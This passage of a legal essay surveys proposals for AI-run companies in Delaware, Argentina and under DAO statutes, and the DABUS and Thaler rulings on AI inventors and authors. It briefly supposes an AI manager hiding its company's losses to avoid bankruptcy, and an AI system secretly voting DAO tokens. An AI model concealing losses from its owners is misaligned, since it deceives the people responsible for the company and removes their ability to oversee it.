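Since then the United States and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies to report the people who ultimately own or control them. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks these laws have addressed some of LoPucki's concerns. The US law has done little to address them, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, the kind Bayern was writing about.

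LoPucki's worry would apply even if Ruth stayed on as a member and approved everything the AI system proposed. The company would behave in much the same way, and nobody could question whether it existed. Solum's human trustee, who had to follow a program's investment advice, was in the same position. Ruth's presence would still matter to a creditor or a regulator, because a court could order her to switch the system off.

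### Laws for blockchain organisations

Several American states have passed laws that go part of the way towards letting an AI system run a company, though they were written for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its money and rules in programs called smart contracts, which are stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. Usually the holders of the DAO's digital tokens vote on a proposal, and the programs then move the money without anyone signing for it.

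A DAO that never registers as a legal entity is risky for its members. In 2021 a hacker took about $55 million from bZx, a lending service run by an unregistered DAO. In 2023 a federal judge in California let some of its users proceed with a lawsuit that treated the token holders as partners, each liable for the losses. That same year another federal judge in California penalised its successor, Ooki DAO, for breaking commodities law. Nobody had appeared in court to defend it, and the judge found that it was a "person" under the statute. This made the organisation open to punishment, whereas the railroads had used the word to claim rights.

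Wyoming has let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as a kind of LLC since July 2021. Under the original law, a company could choose "algorithmic" management, in which smart contracts rather than members ran it, as long as somebody could update the contracts. The legislature changed this in 2022, so that now either the members manage the company or they manage it together with the smart contracts. Someone must file the papers, and the company must start with at least one member and keep a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that receives legal documents for it.

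Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 that lets either members or a smart contract manage the company. Utah's act took effect in January 2024 and created a separate type of entity instead of adapting the LLC, but an organiser still has to file its papers and a registered agent has to accept lawsuits. Wyoming's second statute, in force since July 2024, covers nonprofit associations. It requires at least 100 members, the most of any of these laws, but companies can be members as well as people.

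The Virginia General Assembly (2026) has considered its own form of organisation, abbreviated LLD. An LLD's registered agent may be "a person or entity" and handles legal and administrative matters off the blockchain. The text defines a "dissenting participant" as one who votes against using the organisation's assets to pay a court judgment, which suggests that participants could vote on whether to pay one.

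These laws mostly require a human being only for administrative tasks, such as filing a form or receiving a letter. Legislators were thinking of programs that follow fixed rules and carry out members' votes, and nothing in the laws makes a program a member. But a blockchain does not check whether a person or an AI system controls an account, so an AI system could buy tokens and vote with them, and the organisation might never find out.

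### Delaware's draft for a company with an AI manager

More than a million businesses have registered in Delaware, so a new type of company there would attract more attention than one in most other places. In a July 2026 commentary for Fortune, the state's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who heads the legal technology company Norm Ai, argued for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. They said that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail, and that a legal form would give people who suffer harm a specific entity to bring claims against.

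The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated 2 June, with no sponsor or bill number. State representative Cyndie Romer told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it includes a tax.

An AI agent would run each AIC as its manager. Each AIC would also have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company of some kind. The member would set the company up, sign its filings and receive its profits, and could retrain or replace the AI agent. If the company lost its manager, the member would have to run the business until a new manager was in place, which would have to happen within 30 days.

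In the draft, "person" has its usual meaning in Delaware law, but "when used with respect to the manager" it also means an AI agent. The manager is also "an agent of the AIC", although under the American summary of agency law software cannot be an agent. An AI system would have these legal powers by name but no way to protect them, because the operating agreement binds the AI agent but only the company and the member may enforce it.

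A version of Bayern's plan would fail under this draft, which is so exact on the point that it may well have been written with his plan in mind. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement may not change that rule. A member who dies or goes bankrupt stops being a member. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which blocks the simplest way for two companies to own each other. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask a court to dissolve an AIC that acts unlawfully or runs short of capital.

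Under the June draft, an AIC can sue and be sued, but only the member may start a lawsuit for it. If a customer refused to pay, the AI manager could send reminders but could not take the customer to court unless the member agreed. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reported instead that an AIC could sue in its own name at the AI agent's direction.

Another clause addresses the problem that divided the judges in *Quoine*, where nobody knew what two trading programs were doing. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" it has. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinary careful person would foresee. A wholesaler run by an AI agent could not easily deny knowing that Dana's order for 1,000 boxes of cups was a mistake.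 The presumption about knowledge may go too far, since a model trained on much of the internet could derive an enormous number of facts it never uses.

The member is protected from the company's debts, and is not liable for what the AIC does merely because the AIC was the member's tool or agent, so long as the company was "adequately capitalized" at the time. That means, among other things, that the company can pay its debts as they fall due and holds at least the minimum cash that the secretary of state sets. The member loses this protection if there is fraud, or if the member lets the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

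The capital rules are hard to reconcile. The member must add money "as necessary" to keep the company adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty. On a literal reading, if an AIC with $1 million loses a $5 million lawsuit, the member must make up the difference. But another section makes the company's debts solely its own. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

For now, the form would exist only in a trial. A committee including the attorney general and the chief justice would approve each application, and could exempt the applicant from particular state rules if the agency in charge agreed. Each test could last 24 months, and the whole act would expire three years after becoming law. The applicant would have to be a Delaware entity and show that it could shut the AI agent down. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to tell them who was behind it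 and how to complain. Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez thought an AI agent could raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an ordinary LLC because of the "human touches" in the process.

### What Argentina's government proposed

The publicity from President Javier Milei's government went further than its drafting. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, with human shareholders optional. According to the newspaper El Cronista, Argentine law at the time did not recognise a company without persons, either human beings or legal persons represented by humans, and most companies needed at least two members.

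Argentina's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), produced on 28 May 2026, would replace the companies law of 1972. Under article 1, a company would still need "one or more persons" who agree to contribute to it. Article 14 would create the automated company, defined as any company that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Such a company would have to declare this in its founding document and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause.

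An automated company has no workers, but people still manage it. Under article 88, only human beings or legal persons can manage a company, and a legal person that takes the job must appoint one human being to do it. Article 102 lets managers use AI to make decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results. They are liable only if they are at fault, so a manager who supervised carefully would not be liable for an unforeseeable error.

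The draft also has a section on DAOs, which come closer to the government's description. A DAO can run wholly or partly by itself under rules written in code. It needs a promoter to found it and at least one human representative for acts that require a human being. The promoter has unlimited liability for the obligations of setting it up, which The Next Web treats as one of the human safeguards. But under article 262, the company takes over those obligations when it registers, and the promoter is no longer liable for them. After that, a representative is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions.

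The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that a company with no clearly accountable human creates the gap in responsibility that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, thought AI agents deserved no more legal standing than a laptop.

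Milei published his answer on 18 June as an official communiqué, the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he wrote, legal personality is more useful, because it gives people who are harmed identifiable assets to claim against rather than nothing. He also thought Harari had contradicted himself. Harari feared that an AI system would be reckless because it cannot go to prison, but also supposed that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. If the second view is right, Milei argued, AI firms might take fewer risks than human managers.

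The first argument, which Delaware's officials also make, has merit, but it assumes that the company has a net worth, and article 14 does not set a minimum. The argument about bankruptcy is weaker, because an AI system that would do anything to keep its company in business might hide a loss as readily as avoid one, and the company's owners can always start another.

The proposal was still a bill in August. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), in the newspaper La Nación, reported that the governing party had revived the stalled debate in a Senate committee on 11 August. Later that month, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to amend the bill after objections, and that the main change would concern automated companies.

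A separate, stricter bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, but each would need a human living in Argentina who is permanently responsible for the system's lawful operation. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the managers, and any owners who had tolerated the vacancy, would become personally liable for debts that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would have to buy insurance. In effect, limited liability would depend on keeping a human in the post. This is a stronger incentive than a fine because the owners would lose the protection they formed the company to get.

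### Brensing's pilot in Europe

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, proposes a structure that needs no new statute. Humans control a holding company, which owns one or more operating companies, each limited to a stated purpose. An AI system acts through an operating company, which owns property, signs contracts and appears in court. If something goes wrong, the humans can take back control through the holding company.

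Brensing wants to establish a way for humans and AI systems to cooperate before anyone knows whether such systems are conscious, and he keeps the question of legal powers strictly separate from that of moral status. A pilot with EU limited companies is "under development". The plan relies on ordinary legal arrangements that groups of companies already use. In some EU countries, a human would have to sign for the operating company too. Germany, for example, requires the managing director of a limited company to be a natural person.

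The holding company also has limited liability, so it is not quite the source of ultimate human liability that he describes. If the operating company ran out of money, a victim would need a special reason to reach the holding company, and then another to reach the people who own it.

### Zucca on a hundred small companies

Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, examined this weakness in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when anyone would still have enough reason to prevent harm. An AI-run company costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among any number of them.

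To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI-run delivery business has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $5 million of harm. The expected cost is $50,000 a year. If a single company with $1 million of capital runs the business, it can lose at most that $1 million, so its expected cost is only $10,000 a year and the victims bear the rest.

Now the owner splits the same business among 100 companies with $10,000 each. The total capital is still $1 million, but only the company that causes the accident loses its money. The owner's expected cost falls to 1% of $10,000, or $100.

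This affects what the owner will spend on safety. A better sensor that halved the risk would prevent $25,000 of expected harm a year. It would save the single company $5,000 a year, and the owner of the 100 companies $50. If the sensor costs $4,000 a year, only the single company would buy it.

Requiring every company to hold $10,000 makes no difference, because every company already does. If a regulator made the owner merge the companies three at a time, each would hold $30,000, but the expected cost would rise only to $300, a small fraction of $10,000. Zucca finds more generally that even entities of a few units keep most of the shield.

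His second point is that thousands of AI-run companies might use the same model, so one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once. Insurance works because businesses seldom all have accidents in the same year. If a defect caused a $5 million accident at each of the 100 companies in the example, the harm would total $500 million, while the companies could pay only $1 million. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under present liability rules.

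Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans together and sells them to investors. A bank that sells all its loans has little reason to check who is borrowing, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. Here the developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who never had the chance to set a price. He concludes that 5% is far too little in this case, and that the developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that companies using its model cannot pay, as well as all the harm from the model's defects if nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does.

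His third point is about how regulators calculate capital. EU rules require an insurer to hold enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving a year, which covers all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 500 years can fall outside that limit, so an insurer could meet the requirement in full and have almost no reward for making the failure less likely.

Zucca would allow AI entities limited liability on certain conditions. Courts would combine the liability of all companies under common control, so the owner in the example would gain nothing by dividing the business. Developers would pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to cover it. Regulators would judge a capital rule by the behaviour it encourages as well as by whether the company survives.

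The Delaware draft meets the first condition only by accident. It allows one Delaware company to be the member of many AICs, although the committee would have to approve each one during the trial. The member's duty to add capital might make the member's money available as well as the AIC's own, if a court enforced the duty and the member had any money. The draft puts no special liability on the model's developer, who need not be the member or have any part in the company.

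## AI systems named as inventors and authors, 2018–2026

A company run by an AI system could own patents and copyrights as other companies do, usually because a human inventor or author signs them over. But if the AI system itself designed the product or made the picture, there may be no human to sign them over. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years testing such cases. Beginning in 2018, he applied for patents naming one of his AI systems as the only inventor, and later for a copyright naming another as the only author. He lost nearly everywhere, mostly over the meaning of a word or two in a statute.

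### A food container and an emergency light

Thaler's system, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), consists of artificial neural networks, which are programs that loosely imitate connected brain cells. By his account, networks that each hold a memory link into chains that represent ideas, and the system strengthens the chains that lead to useful results. He credited it with two inventions, a food container with a fractal profile and a light that attracts attention in an emergency. He applied for British patents on both in the autumn of 2018 and later applied in other countries. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued several of the cases for him.

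A patent gives its owner a monopoly on an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years, in return for publishing how the invention works. The application must name the inventor, who is often not the applicant, since employers commonly own what their staff invent. Stephen Thaler declared that his AI system DABUS, and not he, had made the inventions in his applications, and that he should get the patents because he owned DABUS.

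Even if Thaler had won every case, DABUS would only have been named as the inventor. The patents would have been in Thaler's name, and only he could have sued a company that copied the container.

No court determined whether DABUS had really invented anything without human help. The British patent office accepts a statement about an invention's origin if it appears honest, the American office chose not to dispute Thaler's account, and in Australia both sides agreed to it. The judges therefore had to assume that no human had contributed to the inventions. Such inventions may be rarer in practice than Thaler's applications suggested.

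### South Africa and Australia

South Africa's patent office granted a patent with DABUS as inventor in July 2021, and no other office has done the same. According to Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor*, the South African office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements. It did not have to explain how software could be an inventor, so the grant has had little influence abroad. American judges later dismissed the grant in two sentences because the South African office had not been interpreting American law.

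Thaler's only court victory came in the same month. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor under the Patents Act, which does not define the word. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", which can describe a person or a thing. He also reasoned that the act aims to promote innovation, and that refusing to recognise machine inventors would leave some good inventions without a patent. He treated inventorship as separate from ownership, so a machine could be an inventor without being able to apply for a patent or hold one.

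Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed Beach in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). The act allows a patent to go to a person who is the inventor, or to someone who receives the invention from the inventor, by assignment or otherwise. Beach had read these as separate routes, so that Thaler could use the second without a human inventor. The five judges held that both routes must begin with a human inventor, because "something without a legal identity cannot give effect to an assignment." They also thought Beach had treated the policy he preferred as the purpose of the act. In November 2022 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

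Beach had worried that if DABUS was not the inventor, nobody could be. The five judges also rejected this. They wrote that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, so Thaler and the government could not settle it by agreeing that he wasn't one. A court that considered the question might have given some weight to Thaler's owning the source code and the computer and paying to run them. Thaler made a similar argument in Germany and Switzerland, with more success.

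### Why "individual" excludes software

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that specialises in patents, held that an inventor must be a human being. It based this on the wording of the statute and declined to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2012, in a case about torture, that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being. The Dictionary Act also lists corporations and other bodies as persons "as well as individuals", which implies that a corporation is not an individual.

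The rest of the Patent Act fits this reading. An inventor must swear that "such individual believes himself or herself" to be the original inventor. Thaler submitted this oath on behalf of DABUS, along with a document transferring all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself.

Thaler pointed out that another section of the act lets "whoever invents" something obtain a patent. "Whoever" covers companies, but the section applies only to those who meet the act's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor. The court had already held that neither corporations nor state governments can be inventors.

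Under American law, neither an AI system nor a company can be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual," a word that seldom covers companies in statutes. The railroads' lawyers in the nineteenth century had a more useful word in "person," which already covered companies in many statutes. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

### The cow and the calf

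Even if a court had accepted DABUS as the inventor, Thaler would have needed a legal basis for owning the patents. An employer can claim an employee's invention under a statute or contract, but Thaler did not employ DABUS, and it could not sign a contract.

Thaler relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. A farmer who owns a cow, for example, also owns her calf. Thaler argued that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS, which had produced them. He added that he was the first person to possess the inventions.

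In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin, writing for five judges of the UK Supreme Court, considered whether Stephen Thaler could obtain patents for inventions he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. The Patents Act 1977 allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone who was entitled to the invention when it was made "by virtue of any enactment or rule of law", or to a successor of either, and "to no other person". Thaler argued that accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, was such a rule of law.

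Kitchin found two faults in this argument. First, every route to a patent depends on an inventor, who must be a natural person, and by Thaler's own account there was none. Second, the rule of accession concerns tangible property that comes from other tangible property, whereas DABUS had produced concepts and descriptions. Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to those, but gave little explanation.

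One reason might be that a calf has to belong to somebody, since two farmers can't both keep it, whereas any number of people can use an idea for a container at once. Everybody may use the idea unless a statute gives one person a monopoly, and then the statute decides who that person is.

Accession would also work badly for most AI systems in use today. Thaler ran DABUS on his own computer, but chatbot users typically rent access to a company's model. If the owner of a machine owned its inventions, that company would initially own whatever its customers' chatbots invented, and customers would depend on its terms of service for any rights to those inventions.

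One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, had agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but would still have let the applications proceed. Thaler had honestly stated who he believed the inventor was and why he claimed the right to the patents, and Birss thought the patent office should not judge whether that claim was sound. Kitchin replied that the office need not investigate plausible statements but can reject one that is legally impossible.

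The European Patent Office, which handles applications for many countries at once, had reached a similar result in December 2021. Its appeal board held that the inventor must be a person with legal capacity, because the European Patent Convention gives the inventor the right to the patent. As an alternative, Thaler had offered an application that named no inventor and based his right to the patent on his ownership of the machine. The board rejected it because the convention lists who can have that right, and the owner of a machine is not on the list. As quoted by Just Patent Law (2022), the board wrote that naming an inventor serves mainly to protect the inventor's rights and to show where the applicant's right comes from, and naming a machine without legal capacity does neither.

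Kitchin noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". If he had, Kitchin wrote, the outcome might well have been different.

### Thaler as the inventor after all

In Germany, Thaler did claim to be the inventor, as a last resort. His preferred version of the form named only DABUS. He also proposed versions that involved him to different degrees, and the final one named him as the inventor, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. Germany's highest civil court, the BGH (2024), accepted only that version. It held in its headnotes that naming a human is both possible and necessary even where an AI system found the invention. The note about DABUS is legally irrelevant, so the patent office cannot reject the form because of it. But naming a human is not enough if the applicant also asks to add to the description of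 the invention that an AI system created it.

Heise's *BGH on Dabus* quotes the German judges as requiring a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall success. Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI cannot be named as inventor* interprets this as a low bar, since the contribution need not be inventive or substantial, and takes the court to mean that every AI-generated invention has some human behind it. If that reading is right, an invention with no human inventor can hardly exist in Germany, and Thaler's test case loses its premise.

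Switzerland reached nearly the same result in June 2025. According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), the court upheld the refusal to list DABUS but allowed part of Thaler's appeal. A human can be the inventor if they contribute to the AI system's work and recognise that the result is an invention. *Who can be an inventor?*, from the university USI in Lugano, describes the required contribution as significant and inventive, which sounds stricter than the German test. The application went on to examination with Thaler as the inventor.

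Japan's patent office told Thaler to name a human inventor, and when he refused, it rejected his patent application. In January 2025 the Intellectual Property High Court held that the Japanese Patent Act provides only for inventions by natural persons. The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, reported the dismissal and hoped that legislators would resolve whether patents can protect AI inventions.

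Thaler could presumably have had ordinary patents from the start if he had named himself as inventor and not mentioned DABUS. An applicant who cares more about getting a patent than setting a precedent has good reason to do the same, and a patent office that does not investigate who the inventor was will seldom notice.

### *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*

Copyright protects original works such as books, music and pictures. In the United States, it begins as soon as the author creates the work, without any application, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing someone for copying it.

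In May 2019 Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the author as the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, and himself as the owner. The office refused because no human had created it. A trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025.

The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) is more interesting than the American patent ruling, because the Copyright Act does not define "author" and the judges had to look for clues. Judge Patricia Millett found seven:

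- A copyright belongs to the author at once, so the author must be able to own property.
- It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- Some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
- Transferring a copyright requires a signature.
- The act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions.
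- Wherever the act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

Several of these clues are weak on their own. Companies can count as authors even though they have no widows, and Millett accepted that an author need not have children or a conventional signature. She also mentioned that American law in the nineteenth century recognised married women as authors but forbade them to own the copyright in their books, which weakens the first clue. She relied on all the clues together and on history. The Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current act. In 1978 a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright compared computers to typewriters, which do nothing until a human being uses them.

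Thaler warned that the rule would discourage people from making creative machines. Millett answered that people can still own works they make with AI, and that the machines don't respond to economic incentives. She allowed that later machines might, giving the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, but left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

### A machine on the payroll

American copyright law allows a company, not just a human, to be an author. If an employee writes a manual as part of the job, the manual is a "work made for hire" and the employer is "considered the author". Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, so the picture was his.

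Thaler's argument that the picture was a work made for hire failed three times, for three different reasons. The Copyright Office's review board pointed out that he had no contract with the machine. The trial judge held that the work-for-hire rule only transfers a copyright from one party to another, and that a picture without a human author has no copyright to transfer. On appeal, Judge Millett reasoned that because Congress wrote that employers are "considered" the authors, the law implies that someone else created the work, and that this creator must be human, like any other author.

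The word "employee" was also a problem for Thaler. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the general law of agency determines who counts as an employee under this rule. Under the summary of that law, software cannot be an agent, so it would be odd to find that software can be an employee, which is a kind of agent.

If Thaler had succeeded, he would have owned the copyright and the machine would have gained nothing. An employee who makes a work for hire also has no copyright in it, but is paid a salary.

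Thaler's better argument was that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. But he raised it only in court, which was too late, after repeatedly telling the Copyright Office that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". Millett therefore did not rule on the argument.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case and gave no reasons. The refusal sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider human authorship in a future case.

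### What a legislature could change

Nothing in the DABUS rulings would prevent a legislature from recognizing AI systems as inventors. Kitchin agreed with a colleague who had written that if patents are to cover inventions made by machines, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended." The Australian judges thought the matter needed fairly urgent attention and listed people who might own such a patent, including the owner of the computer, the developer of the software, the owner of its source code and whoever supplied the data. A legislature that chose any of them would be giving a right to an existing person, whether a human being or a company, with the AI system named as inventor.

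The US Constitution allows Congress to give exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors", and the Copyright Office argued in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that "Authors" there means human beings. If that is correct, Congress may not be able to extend copyright to machine-made pictures. Judge Millett did not decide this question because the Copyright Act was enough to settle the case.

The judges also did not rule that an AI system can never be a legal person. Nobody asked them to, because Thaler accepted in every case that DABUS was not one. But lawyers could take sentences from the opinions out of context, such as Millett's "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," which she wrote to explain a provision about joint authors. A court that quoted it in a dispute over an AI company's contract would be treating it as a ruling on a question her court had not decided, as Field did with Waite's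 remark.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, welcomes the ruling but expects it to have little practical effect, because works that people make with AI remain eligible for protection. Thaler had asked about pictures that no human claims to have made, but in practice someone usually claims to have made a picture.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, a program that produces pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. The picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register the copyright and named himself as the author. He told the Copyright Office that he had written at least 624 prompts before he was satisfied, and had then edited the picture with other software. The office was willing to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated.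 He refused, and the office rejected his application in 2023.

The office had taken the same approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* earlier that year. Its author kept the copyright in the text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures, which Midjourney had made.

In January 2025 the Copyright Office explained its reasoning in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the office concluded that with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control over the expression. Its example was a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The program had to choose the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, and it also gave the cat a human hand that the prompt had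 not requested. In the office's view, writing more prompts does not help, because the user gets another result without gaining more control over it.

The report does allow someone who gives the program her own drawing to claim copyright in whatever remains visible of it in the result. Someone who edits the output, or creatively selects and arranges several outputs, can claim copyright in the edits or the arrangement. The office advised Congress not to change the law.

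Allen sued the Copyright Office in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024. His main comparison is with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court ruled that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had made the image, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen argues that his choices with Midjourney deserve the same treatment. In January 2026 the government asked the judge to uphold the refusal without a trial (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to the summary on Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page, the government argues that Allen is claiming authorship of expression that Midjourney created. Both sides have asked for judgment, and the page listed no ruling as of June 2026.

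Allen offers his 624 attempts as a measure of effort, but someone who really controlled the picture might have needed far fewer. American copyright does not reward effort in any case, as the Supreme Court held in 1991 when it refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. The comparison with photography is harder for the government to answer. A wildlife photographer may take thousands of frames, keep one, and own the copyright, although she did not decide what the bird would do. The difference is that she chose where to stand and when to press the button, and the picture directly shows the results of those choices. Midjourney's users can make similar choices when they mark one area of a picture and have the program redo it, and those cases will probably be the hardest to decide.

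### A picture in Beijing

IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* mentions that Chinese courts have protected some pictures of this kind. The best-known ruling came in November 2023 from the Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, another picture generator, to make a portrait of a young woman, and had posted it on social media. A blogger named Liu removed his watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem.

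The court held that Li was the author. He had chosen the prompts and their order, set the technical parameters and adjusted both after seeing earlier results, and the judges thought this reflected his personal taste and judgement. They ruled out the model because it was not a person, and its designers because they had no part in creating the picture. Liu had to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about $70.

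Li did roughly what Allen did, with far fewer attempts. American and Chinese officials agree that the software is only a tool, but they differ over whether someone who instructs a tool this capable has created the result or only described what they want to see. The Chinese approach is easier for users but requires evidence. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because the person who generated them had no proper record of how she did it.

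### One chemist and one machine

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has moved in the opposite direction from the Copyright Office, becoming more favorable to applicants who use AI. In February 2024 it told its examiners to ask whether each human named as an inventor had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. The test came from the 1998 case *Pannu v. Iolab* and had been used in disputes between human co-inventors. Owning or overseeing the AI system was not enough on its own.

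A new director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions on 28 November 2025. Under the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the same standard applies to every invention, whether or not the inventor used AI. The *Pannu* test is used to decide whether several people are joint inventors. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so the test doesn't apply when only one human is involved. Examiners instead use the older test of conception, under which the inventor must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in his or her own mind. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and software.

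Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where officials watch for different things but the rules stay the same. They attribute it to a change of administration, and no court had changed the law in between.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that will block a certain enzyme. The model supplies the structure and a recipe, and she makes the molecule and finds that it works. In Switzerland, recognising the invention would count towards making her the inventor, but she would also need to show what she contributed to the AI system's work. In Germany, asking the question and testing the answer may well be enough. In the United States in 2024, she would have had to show a significant contribution, such as writing the prompt in a way that drew out this particular solution.

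By the time the chemist applies for a patent, she has the complete idea in her mind, but she got it from the model. If a colleague had given her the same structure and recipe, the colleague would be the inventor. The 2025 guidance compares AI to laboratory equipment, which hides this difficulty, because a microscope doesn't give its user a finished idea. On a strict reading of the conception test, nobody invented the molecule and she should not get a patent.

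She would probably get a patent anyway, because examiners generally accept the names on an application. But if she later sued a rival for copying the molecule, the rival's lawyers could demand her exchanges with the model and argue that she had conceived nothing. A patent that names the wrong inventor can be invalid, and here there would be no right inventor to name instead.

### Britain's copyright without a human author

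Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers "computer-generated" works, which it defines as works with no human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating such a work as its author. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the year the work was made. Ireland, New Zealand and several other countries have similar provisions.

Thaler might have won if he had claimed British copyright instead of a British patent on the same facts. British copyright law treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and Thaler plainly qualified because he built, ran and paid for the machine. This statutory rule gives a machine's owner much of what he would have got through accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing owns what it produces, but it gives the machine no rights.

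With a rented AI system the words are much less clear. A user types a prompt, while a company trained the model and runs the servers, and the picture requires both. The leading case, from 2006, concerned a coin-operated pool game. The judge, Kitchin, who ruled on DABUS 17 years later, held that the programmer rather than the player had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. The player had contributed only skill at the game. A person who writes a long description of a picture does more than the pool player did, but a company that builds a general model knows less about what will appear than the game's programmer did.

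The rule may also conflict with the rest of copyright law. A British work must be original to qualify, which courts now take to mean that it is the author's own intellectual creation. A work that by definition has no human author would have difficulty meeting that standard.

The UK government consulted on section 9(3) until February 2025. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*, the responses showed that the provision was uncertain and that people rarely relied on it. The government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. IPKat explains that the government will keep the provision under review but would prefer to remove it, to encourage and protect human creativity. Removal would need an act of Parliament.

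Without section 9(3), anyone in Britain could copy a picture that a machine had made alone. Everyone who uses a picture generator would then have a reason to claim to be an ordinary author, as Allen does. British judges would have to decide how many choices make someone an author, and whether the company that built the generator made some of those choices.

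## Whether chatbot output is protected speech, and whose right it is, 2023–2026

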